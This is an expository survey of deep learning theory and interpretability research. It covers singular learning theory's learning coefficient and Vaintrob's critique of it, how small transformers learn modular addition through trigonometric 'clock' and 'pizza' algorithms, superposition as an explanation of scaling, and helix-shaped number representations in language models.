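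It is still surprising that a linear model should do so well. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob suggests a reason in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, which he presents as a "hot take" that may be wrong. He makes four assumptions:

1. A network's computation splits, at least locally, into many features that each occupy only a few dimensions, and the network processes these features separately or in small groups.
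2. The data for each feature are fairly smooth.
3. The function the network has to learn is close to linear over short distances.
4. Many weight updates noticeably affect only a small cluster of similar examples.

An update of this kind is then a small linear regression on one cluster. Without the first assumption, there would be no clusters of neighbours to learn from, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all far apart. If the account is right, a network should resemble a collection of regressions at different levels of detail more than a single regression. The account should also work best for local facts, such as completing "Barack" with "Obama", and less well when a network learns a general rule.

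This would be a common-features explanation, since the network and the regression would share the local linear problem. At least the fourth assumption is easy to test by making a single update and counting the examples whose outputs change. Until someone checks these assumptions in a network that shows double descent, the account gives a reason to expect the explanation to transfer but no evidence that it does.

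### What the learning coefficient measures

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* usually keeps the network's size fixed and lets the number of examples grow. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability rather than choosing one setting. That probability is proportional to the setting's prior probability multiplied by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them.

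The *free energy* F of a region of weight settings is minus the logarithm of the region's total probability, before dividing by the total for all regions. Watanabe proved that for large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its *learning coefficient*. Regions with a lower free energy are more probable. As in the magnet, one term favours the best arrangements and the other favours regions with many good arrangements.

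λ measures how fast the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. The volume of settings whose loss is within δ of the minimum is proportional to δ^λ for small δ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. For the loss w², these settings lie between −√δ and √δ, so λ is 1/2. A loss with d weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has λ = d/2.

If the loss doesn't depend on some of the weights, λ is smaller. In Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a sum of eight squares, which has λ = 4 even if there are ten weights. In the network trained to reach ab = 6, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, because multiplying a and dividing b by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The theory calls a minimum with such flat directions *singular*. On average, a Bayesian learner's test error exceeds the lowest possible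 error by about λ/n.

The formula predicts that learning can jump between kinds of solution. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. The simple solution is more probable while 0.01n is less than 5 log n, which holds up to about 4,200 examples. The accurate one then becomes more probable, a switch the theory calls a *phase transition*. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the same argument to warn that training might favour a simple but unintended solution even when the data specify the intended one perfectly.

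### A small correction that changes the limit

The theory's predictions depend on the exact shape of the loss near its minimum. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and let K be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. If K = w⁴, the settings with K below δ lie between −δ^(1/4) and δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If K = w⁴ + εw² for any positive ε, however small, then λ = 1/2, because εw² is much larger than w⁴ when w is close enough to zero.

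The two terms are equal at w = √ε. With K = w⁴, Bayesian learning concentrates on weights within about n^(−1/4) of zero, and this distance falls to √ε when n = 1/ε², or about 10,000 examples if ε is 0.01. w⁴ describes learning well when there are fewer examples than this, but the quadratic term dominates when there are many more.

We can follow the change by calculating how fast the free energy grows with log n. This rate equals n times the average of K, and it plays the role of λ at a given number of examples. For ε = 0.01 and a flat prior, it is:

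| Examples | Effective λ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

The limit theorem gives a learning coefficient of 1/2 for the true loss, but this describes learning from a thousand examples poorly. The idealised loss w⁴ gives 1/4, which is close to the behaviour at that sample size, although it is wrong in the limit. So a singular model can be useful even when the real loss isn't singular, if we know the range of sample sizes n in which it holds.

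### Vaintrob's argument about the theory's reach

Vaintrob doubts that anyone knows this range for realistic networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the theory is correct for a fixed network with enough data, and he admires much of the work done in its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Watanabe's theorem describes the real loss only if the real loss has exactly the assumed singularity.
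2. Exact singularities are rare. Almost any small error in the idealised loss removes them, just as εw² does. Such errors could come from a network approximating a polynomial with S-shaped functions, or from rounding.
3. Networks have a great many weights, so the error in the free energy can be very large at realistic amounts of data. In the worst case, the theorem needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.
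4. So the theorem's truth doesn't show that it describes realistic networks. That has to be checked case by case.
5. In two cases where one can check, it fails.

Vaintrob mentions an exception to the second premise. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the loss exactly unchanged for any data, so this kind of flat direction remains. He thinks its effect on λ is small compared with what researchers measure.

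The example with w⁴ illustrates the third premise. At n = 100, leaving out εw² makes the free energy too low by only 0.033. With a million independent weights of this kind, the error is 33,000, and probabilities depend on the exponential of the free energy. But the error per weight is still small, and the effective λ is within about 6% of the idealised value. High dimension is therefore a bigger problem when we compare the probabilities of two solutions than when we estimate λ to within a few per cent. Vaintrob himself says that these general considerations aren't decisive, because approximations often work even where a worst-case analysis can't guarantee that they will.

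Vaintrob's argument therefore depends on the two cases. In modular addition, a network has to add numbers and keep only the remainder, as on a clock face. He cites a mean-field analysis of Bayesian learning on this task whose predictions agree with experiments. According to that analysis, each hidden neuron's incoming weights are random draws from a fixed distribution, and the many neurons together give approximately the right answer. The leading term of the free energy comes from this distribution, not from a basin around any singularity, and it is irrational, whereas λ is always rational.

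The other case is a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a matrix M. The loss has a useful singularity if some of M's singular values are exactly zero. The formula then applies once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. But according to Vaintrob, the singular values of real weight matrices mostly follow a power law, with the ith proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

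Strengths that follow a power law have no gap between the large and the negligible. Suppose α = 0.4 and we treat the strength of every mode after the thousandth as zero. The thousandth strength is about 0.063, so the formula requires n to be much larger than 1/0.063², or about 250. The next strength is only 0.04% smaller, and treating it as zero requires n to be much smaller than about 250, so no amount of data satisfies both conditions.

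This is the stronger of the two cases because it doesn't depend on a rival theory, but it is still incomplete. Vaintrob says he has left out much of the mathematics, and he suggests two ways to rescue the prediction: the modes that don't follow the power law might matter most, or factorising a weight matrix might be a poor model of how networks learn.

### The case for the theory, and the tests so far

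Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues base their case on experiments as well as the theorem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights found by gradient descent need not be the most probable ones in the Bayesian sense, but they value the theory because it has been a useful guide in experiments. In one of these, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then settled on a memorised one with a higher estimate. A Bayesian learner would move between these solutions in the same order as it saw more data.

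Murfet's evidence includes *toy models of superposition*, very small networks that have to store more features than they have neurons. Their weights form geometric figures such as triangles and squares, and the networks move from one figure to another in steps. Murfet describes the match between the theory and Bayesian learning as quite solid in these models, and says that gradient descent also seems to follow the Bayesian preference. He adds that the terms left out of nL + λ log n are "not insignificant" at the sample sizes in these experiments, so the formula is only part of the explanation even in these models.

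*Grokking* is harder to explain with the formula. A network that groks fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later, and often suddenly. The number of training examples stays the same throughout, so more data can't explain the jump. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore separate which solutions are more probable from when training moves between them. Under the theory, solutions with a lower λ are more probable among those that fit the training data equally well, while the timing of the move depends on the optimiser.

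Cullen and colleagues also derive λ in the generic case for networks whose hidden neurons square their input. If there aren't too many neurons, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of neurons. One is subtracted for each neuron because each has an exact rescaling symmetry, so the result doesn't depend on an approximate singularity. They report that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalisation. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) also describes grokking as a first-order transition, without this theory, but Cullen and colleagues say that such accounts don't provide a geometric way to compare solutions.

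In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (December 2025), Anish Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy could also predict when the jump happens. He proposed that the delay depends exponentially on the difference between the free energy before and after the jump. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The trend went in the predicted direction, but the fit was poor. In 60 toy models of superposition, the trend went the other way, and it reversed again when he used another method to detect the jumps. He called that result inconclusive.

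These results provide little evidence for or against Watanabe's theorem. Lakkapragada added the exponential law, borrowing it from chemistry, and used the difference between two states where one would expect the height of the barrier between them. The time a cold magnet takes to reverse, for example, depends on such a barrier. Lakkapragada lists a way to estimate these barriers as future work.

His tests of λ itself are more informative:

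| Network | Prediction for λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network with 100 inputs and rank r | 100r − 0.5r² | Close to 87.3r − 0.43r² |
| Polynomial of degree d | d/2 | Lower than predicted |
| Autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it), with data of rank r | None | Rises in a straight line with r |

For the linear networks, the estimates have the predicted shape and are about 12% too low. These networks had an exact rank, so the assumption that Vaintrob questions was true by construction. The explanation transfers here, but this case doesn't show what happens with a power law.

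The polynomials support Vaintrob's side. Restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the loss nearly flat in some directions. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, then x⁵⁰⁰ is never larger than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss. This is the εw² example again, with an extremely small ε. There were also only 500 examples, too few to determine all the coefficients of the largest polynomials, which had degrees of up to 1,000. Lakkapragada suggests instead that the restriction creates singularities, because different coefficients could give the same function on the interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. The true λ is about d/2, but the estimate depends on the flatness that matters at that amount of data.

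### Measurements that keep their meaning

Researchers estimate λ by starting from the trained weights and letting them wander nearby under small gradient steps with added noise. They then record how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights),

where β sets the strength of the noise. With β = 1, this is the quantity in the table for w⁴ + εw². At 10,000 examples it is 0.37, which isn't the learning coefficient of either loss, but it correctly describes how tightly the data constrain the weight at that scale. It needs no singularity and no limit.

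Vaintrob and Murfet largely agree about this. Vaintrob regards λ̂ as a kind of heat capacity, and he wants researchers to describe it in terms of physics instead of treating it as confirmation of the limit theory. Murfet says that it can sensibly be interpreted as measuring how the loss responds when the weights are disturbed, whatever the relation between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. In 2024 he reported that the estimates were accurate for linear networks, whose true values are known, with up to 100 million weights. For language models he had "basically no idea" whether the absolute values were right, and he trusted changes in λ̂ more than its size. He and his colleagues had used such changes to divide the training of a language model with three million weights into four or five stages.

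*Susceptibilities* carry over in the same way. They measure how an average over nearby weights responds to a small change in the training data, and researchers can compare this response with the effect of actually changing the data. Vaintrob praises work of this kind by Timaeus, the research organisation where Hoogland works. He also cites his own project with Nina Panickssery, in which λ̂ distinguished networks that had memorised modular addition from those that had learned a general method.

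If the limit theory fails, we cannot use λ̂ at one amount of data to predict the free energy at another, or infer from its value which singularity is nearby. Comparing λ̂ between different architectures is also risky. Lakkapragada mentions a preliminary test in which λ̂ was lower for a wide network that had memorised its data than for a small regression that generalised. A fall in λ̂ during a single training run, measured with the same noise throughout, is better evidence that the network's solution has become simpler.

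## Modular addition: one network explained in both ways

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them as usual and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 = 17. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how small networks learn to do this. The task also has exact symmetries, so we can explain the same trained network both structurally and causally.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. An attention layer with four heads combines the two numbers, and a layer of 512 hidden neurons processes the result. The network grokked, solving new pairs only after about 10,000 training steps.

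By then it represented each number x by cos(wx) and sin(wx), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which counts how often the wave repeats as x goes from 0 to 113. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same waves apart from a sign, so there are only 56 distinct frequencies. The network relied on five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### One sum, step by step

Each frequency places the 113 numbers around a circle, with x at an angle of 360° × kx/113. At frequency 14, leaving out whole turns, 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. The network therefore starts from these values:

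| x | cos(wx) | sin(wx) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −0.468 | −0.884 |
| 60 | −0.914 | 0.405 |

Adding the numbers means adding the angles. Two trigonometric identities do this using only products and sums:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) ≈ 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) ≈ 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 lies on this circle. The network then scores every possible answer c with another identity:

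cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is highest, at 1, when c is 17, but 25 scores 0.998 because numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on this circle. The other frequencies help separate them: at frequency 35, for instance, 25 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

### Why waves

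If we add 1 to either number, the right answer also goes up by 1, wrapping around at 113. This is the task's *cyclic symmetry*. On the circle for frequency k, adding s to a number turns its point through the angle ws, whatever the number was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this compactly with complex numbers. If χₖ(x) = e^(2πikx/113), then

χₖ(x + s) = χₖ(s)·χₖ(x).

A shift therefore multiplies each wave by a constant, without mixing frequencies. Waves are the natural coordinates for the task because they turn addition into a separate rotation at each frequency, so the network doesn't need a table with 12,769 entries.

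A few frequencies are enough to describe the weights, and this needs explaining. Finding some waves in the weights would not be surprising, because any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves. The symmetry shows why such a compact solution exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it, since a network that has memorised its training pairs fits them just as well.

We can test the structural explanation by changing the symmetry. In multiplication modulo 97, every number except zero is a power of 5, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 96. The natural waves should then run over the exponents rather than the numbers. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) finds this in a network trained on multiplication. The pattern was faint in waves over the numbers but up to 5.9 times more concentrated in waves over the exponents. For addition,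 switching to exponents made the pattern weaker.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model that does modular addition on images.

### Why these five frequencies

The task has another symmetry. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero constant, all the sums stay correct. Tripling the numbers in 70 + 60 = 17, for example, gives 97 + 67 = 51. But multiplying by a constant u turns the wave of frequency k into the wave of frequency ku. Because 113 is prime, we can turn any nonzero frequency into any other by choosing the right constant. Multiplying by 59, for example, turns 14 into 35.

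The network has no built-in preference either, because each number is a separate symbol and all the symbols get their starting weights in the same random way. The symmetry therefore can't explain why a run uses frequency 14 and not 35, just as it couldn't explain why the pencil fell north. Nanda and colleagues trained the same network from four other random seeds, and each run settled on a different set:

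| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Despite the symmetry, some combinations of frequencies work better than others. With frequencies 1 to 5, a wrong answer next to the right one would score 4.92 out of 5, so the network would barely separate the two. The five frequencies in the main run separate the answers much better.

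The frequencies are also not all equivalent when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 66, frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, and no relabelling that preserves addition turns it into frequency 1. Networks can therefore treat the two differently without breaking the symmetry. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks trained modulo 66 favour frequencies that share a factor with 66.

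To explain which frequencies a particular run ends up using, we need its starting weights and its training pairs. Multiplying every number by a constant usually turns a random 30% of the pairs into a different set, so the training pairs can slightly favour some frequencies, much as a weak outside field favours one direction in a magnet.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) tests the effect of the starting weights. For each of ten starting embeddings (the weights that turn each symbol into a list of numbers), it reports 50 runs with different training data and different starting weights elsewhere. A frequency's strength in the starting embedding correlated at 0.85 with how often that frequency survived. This correlation could have had some other cause, but the paper also describes an intervention in which two frequencies started out much stronger than the rest. The stronger of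 the two always survived.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such a competition works inside a single neuron. They mostly use a network with one hidden layer and the complete addition table modulo 23, so the data favour none of the 11 frequencies. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency. Suppose it squares its input and reads both numbers through a wave with phase φ, which sets where the wave starts. Squaring produces the term

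2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b)).

The part with a + b helps to find the answer only if the neuron's outgoing weights form a wave whose phase ψ is close to 2φ. Each frequency's growth depends on cos(2φ − ψ) and on its current size. A frequency that starts large and well aligned therefore outgrows the others, like the neurons with a head start in the quadratic networks described earlier.

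The trained network used ReLU, so the squaring is an idealisation. He and colleagues checked it by replacing ReLU in the trained network without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x|, but fell to about 4% with x or x³. The network depends on the part of ReLU that has the same value at x and −x, and squaring keeps this symmetry. The check covers only the trained network's computation. He and colleagues analyse training with ReLU separately.

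Their explanation doesn't fully carry over to the transformer. In the 512-neuron network, all 11 frequencies appear, so the network as a whole roughly keeps the symmetry even though each neuron breaks it. The transformer kept only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer causes this change, but say they don't know why.

### Which parts do the work

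Nanda and colleagues traced the waves through the main network:

1. The embedding contains waves at six frequencies, and later parts make significant use of five.
2. Two attention heads multiply waves from the two numbers, one head at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining heads mainly strengthen all five frequencies.
3. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a formula with products of waves at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation.
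4. The output weights read cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the neurons at each key frequency, which makes ten quantities in all.

They then tested this account by intervening on the trained network:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten quantities the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
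| Remove the ten quantities and keep everything else | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, so without the ten quantities the network does worse than chance. Removing everything else improves its performance, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. Self-repair can't hide the effect of a removal in this test, because no layer comes after the hidden neurons to compensate. In the four other runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

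### Clocks and pizzas

These interventions establish the mechanism of one network and give good evidence for four others of the same design. A slightly different design can lead to another mechanism, even when the task and its symmetries are the same. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used addition modulo 59 to compare a standard transformer with one whose attention layer gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles.

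The standard transformer multiplied waves as described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock* algorithm. The other used a method they call the *pizza* algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This average points along half the angle of the sum, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for an answer c is then

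|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°. Their average is at 90°, and doubling this gives 180°, the position of 6. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average lies at the centre of the circle and has no direction, and the method can't add them with this circle alone.

Researchers can use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b and was 32.8% overall. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. For single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

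They also adjusted how strongly attention could depend on the numbers. As they increased this, the algorithm that trained networks used changed sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher setting. So the algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. Networks don't always learn circular embeddings, either. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task did, and about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others had embeddings that traced more complicated curves, which can still combine waves.

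### Representations or cosets?

A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine shuffles of a list. Like the numbers modulo 113, shuffles form a *group*, which means roughly that any two combine into a third and each has another that undoes it. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the account of modular addition to groups in general. Their method uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements.

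*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) summarises the method in three steps. The network turns a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. A rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, so the score is twice the clock's cos(w(a + b − c)).

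According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks on shuffles under identical conditions and found a method based on *cosets* instead. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card of a deck to third place form a coset. If one shuffle does this and the next moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle.

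The two methods overlap. One representation of shuffles uses matrices of zeros and ones, where the entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 exactly when the top card moves to third place. The shuffles for which that entry is 1 form a coset, and combining two facts about the top card corresponds to one term in the matrix product. So activations that match a representation don't show that a network multiplies whole matrices.

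McCracken and colleagues claim to unify all these accounts. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us do arithmetic modulo 91 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number from 0 to 90 lies in both cosets.

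A prime such as 113 doesn't divide up like this, but a neuron at frequency 14 is active for numbers that lie close together on its circle, such as 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Neurons at other frequencies are active for other sets, and the right answer is the number these sets have in common. Their theorem implies that for addition modulo 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer 0.4 points ahead of every other. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits the small number of frequencies that transformers use.

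In their experiments, first-layer neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks looked alike once they relabelled the numbers to give every neuron frequency 1. Replacing neurons with fitted waves also preserved accuracy in many settings, although the later layers of deep transformers needed more complicated formulas.

This is good evidence that clock and pizza networks share a method at a coarse level. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a search program that store their data differently. The shared description explains why a few frequencies are enough, but to predict which sums a network will get wrong after we remove all but one circle, we still need to know whether it is a clock or a pizza.

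The claim is still a conjecture for groups in general. McCracken and colleagues ran their own experiments on modular addition, relied on Stander and colleagues' work for shuffles, and say they haven't explored the groups in between. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still starts from the representation method. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also describes neurons by their frequencies. It finds that in a group that pairs numbers modulo 3 with numbers modulo 5, each neuron converges to one combination of frequencies.

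### Patchworks and the pressure to unify

A network that memorises stores a separate answer for each sum, while one that uses waves applies a single rule to every sum. The philosopher David Freeborn thinks networks usually end up closer to the first case. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) calls this the *fractured understanding hypothesis*: networks often capture real regularities, but with disconnected parts that each work only locally.

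Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can fit the same data with many different patchworks. Gradient descent makes small local improvements, so it tends to find a patchwork before a general rule. Once the patchwork fits the training data, reducing the loss doesn't require changing it. Freeborn argues that unification needs both a simple regularity in the task and some pressure towards simpler solutions. In modular addition, the regularity is the task's symmetry, and the pressure comes from weight decay.

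Nanda and colleagues' results are evidence that pressure plays a role, because their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, however, training and test loss fell together, so the amount of data also affects whether a network memorises first.

The change from patchwork to rule is also more gradual than the sudden jump in test accuracy suggests. In the main run, the wave mechanism developed between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed high. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. He and colleagues found that waves were already growing while their network was memorising, so even then it was not a pure patchwork. The network also gave the right answer to b + a whenever it had memorised a + b, because it adds the two inputs before processing them.

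Freeborn also uses the case in a dispute about whether networks have unifying explanations. Prasetya (2022) argued that they don't, because an explanation that traces a network's parameters applies to essentially one trained network. Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet replied that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. Prasetya's worry is weaker for the five runs of the transformer, because the same derivation covers all of them once we fill in the key frequencies. The pizza network needs a different derivation, but it shares the circles and the symmetry.

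Modular addition can't show that patchworks are the usual outcome, and Freeborn chose it for its clarity, not because it is typical. The evidence for that claim comes from other cases, such as image classifiers that rely on texture instead of shape.

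## From small networks to language models

The transformers that learned addition modulo 113 are tiny compared with large language models, which learn from ordinary text and are too big for anyone to inspect every part. Researchers have still tested some explanations from idealised settings in large networks, and these tests can support different conclusions. A *pattern* carries over if the large network shows the same regularity. A *reason* carries over if the same feature of the system accounts for the pattern in both cases. A *mechanism* carries over if the parts of the large network carry out the same steps.

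### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as a list of m numbers. The model's width, m, is usually at most a few thousand. But a vocabulary can contain more than fifty thousand tokens, and text involves many more concepts than that. Interpretability researchers call a property that a network represents a *feature*, and often picture it as a direction in m-dimensional space. *Superposition* means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

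Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a toy model of this in 2022. Its input x lists the strengths of n features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b).

Row i of W is the direction for feature i, and the loss is the squared difference between y and x.

Suppose a network must represent three features in two dimensions. It could store two features exactly and ignore the third, or it could represent all three as directions 120° apart, so that each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −½. In the second case, if only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the network reads out 1, −½ and −½. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If two features are active, both with strength 1, each comes out at strength ½.

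Sparse features therefore favour superposition. If each feature is active 10% of the time, always with strength 1, the overlapping arrangement has an average loss of about 0.017, compared with 0.1 for ignoring one feature. The advantage disappears if the features are active more than about 46% of the time.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this toy model to explain why wider language models have a lower loss. If the network stores only the m most common features, the loss comes from the features it leaves out. When the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α greater than 1, this loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

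If the network stores every feature, the loss comes from overlaps between features instead. We can estimate these overlaps by rotating the space so that one feature lies along the first axis. The squares of another feature's m coordinates add up to 1. If its direction is random, each square averages 1/m, including the first, which is the squared overlap. A careful arrangement can't do much better, because among many more than m directions, some pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/m, whatever the exact frequencies of the features.

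Liu and colleagues tested both cases by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop rare features, while a modified version that pulled each direction towards length 1 made it keep them. With 10,240 features, the loss in the second case was close to 1/m for three very different frequency distributions. But when a few features are much more common than the rest, the exponent rises above 1. It is roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), a formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to their results and haven't derived.

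They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the weights that produce the model's output. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, such as the real unpredictability of language, they found

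loss due to width ∝ m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from a published law relating the loss to the total number of weights. If the exponent were 1, doubling the width would halve this part of the loss. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of it.

The pattern therefore carried over closely. The measured overlaps also support the proposed explanation, because they test a step between the assumption and the predicted loss. But other causes could produce a similar exponent. Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues expect limited depth to contribute a comparable amount to the loss. They also mention a different toy model, in which many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. That model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, but they think it applies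 mainly to networks with excess capacity.

To help decide between these reasons, one could train otherwise identical language models with different amounts of superposition and see whether the exponent changes, as it does in the toy model. No mechanism carried over, because the average overlap doesn't show which features a language model stores or how later layers use them.

### Adding ordinary numbers

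Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as modular addition does, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar to the trigonometric method for modular addition in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They tested the models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

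In each model, the activations for a number approximately follow a line combined with four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full shape a *generalised helix*. It needs nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

To add 37 and 58, one can add their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 58 | Angle of the sum |
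|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 208.8° | 342° |

These are the angles of 95. All four periods divide 100, so 30 and 130 have the same angles, and only the position along the line distinguishes them.

Part of the structural explanation from modular addition still applies. Adding a fixed amount to any number rotates its position on each circle by a fixed angle and moves it a fixed distance along the line. But this is true for circles of any period, so it doesn't explain why the models use these four periods. Decimal notation probably explains that, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and evenness every two. In addition modulo 113, the frequencies were equivalent and the starting weights determined which ones the network used, whereas ordinary text favours some periods over others. Kantamneni and Tegmark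 included the period of 100 partly because they expected base 10 to matter, so that period is weaker evidence for this explanation than the others.

Finding a helix in the activations doesn't show that a model uses it. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark used interchange interventions on GPT-J, inserting the first number's activation from another sum and measuring how much the score of that sum's answer rose. They then repeated the test with approximations to the activation:

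| What they inserted | Largest rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix produced 86% of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from fitting a very flexible curve. Removing the helix from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

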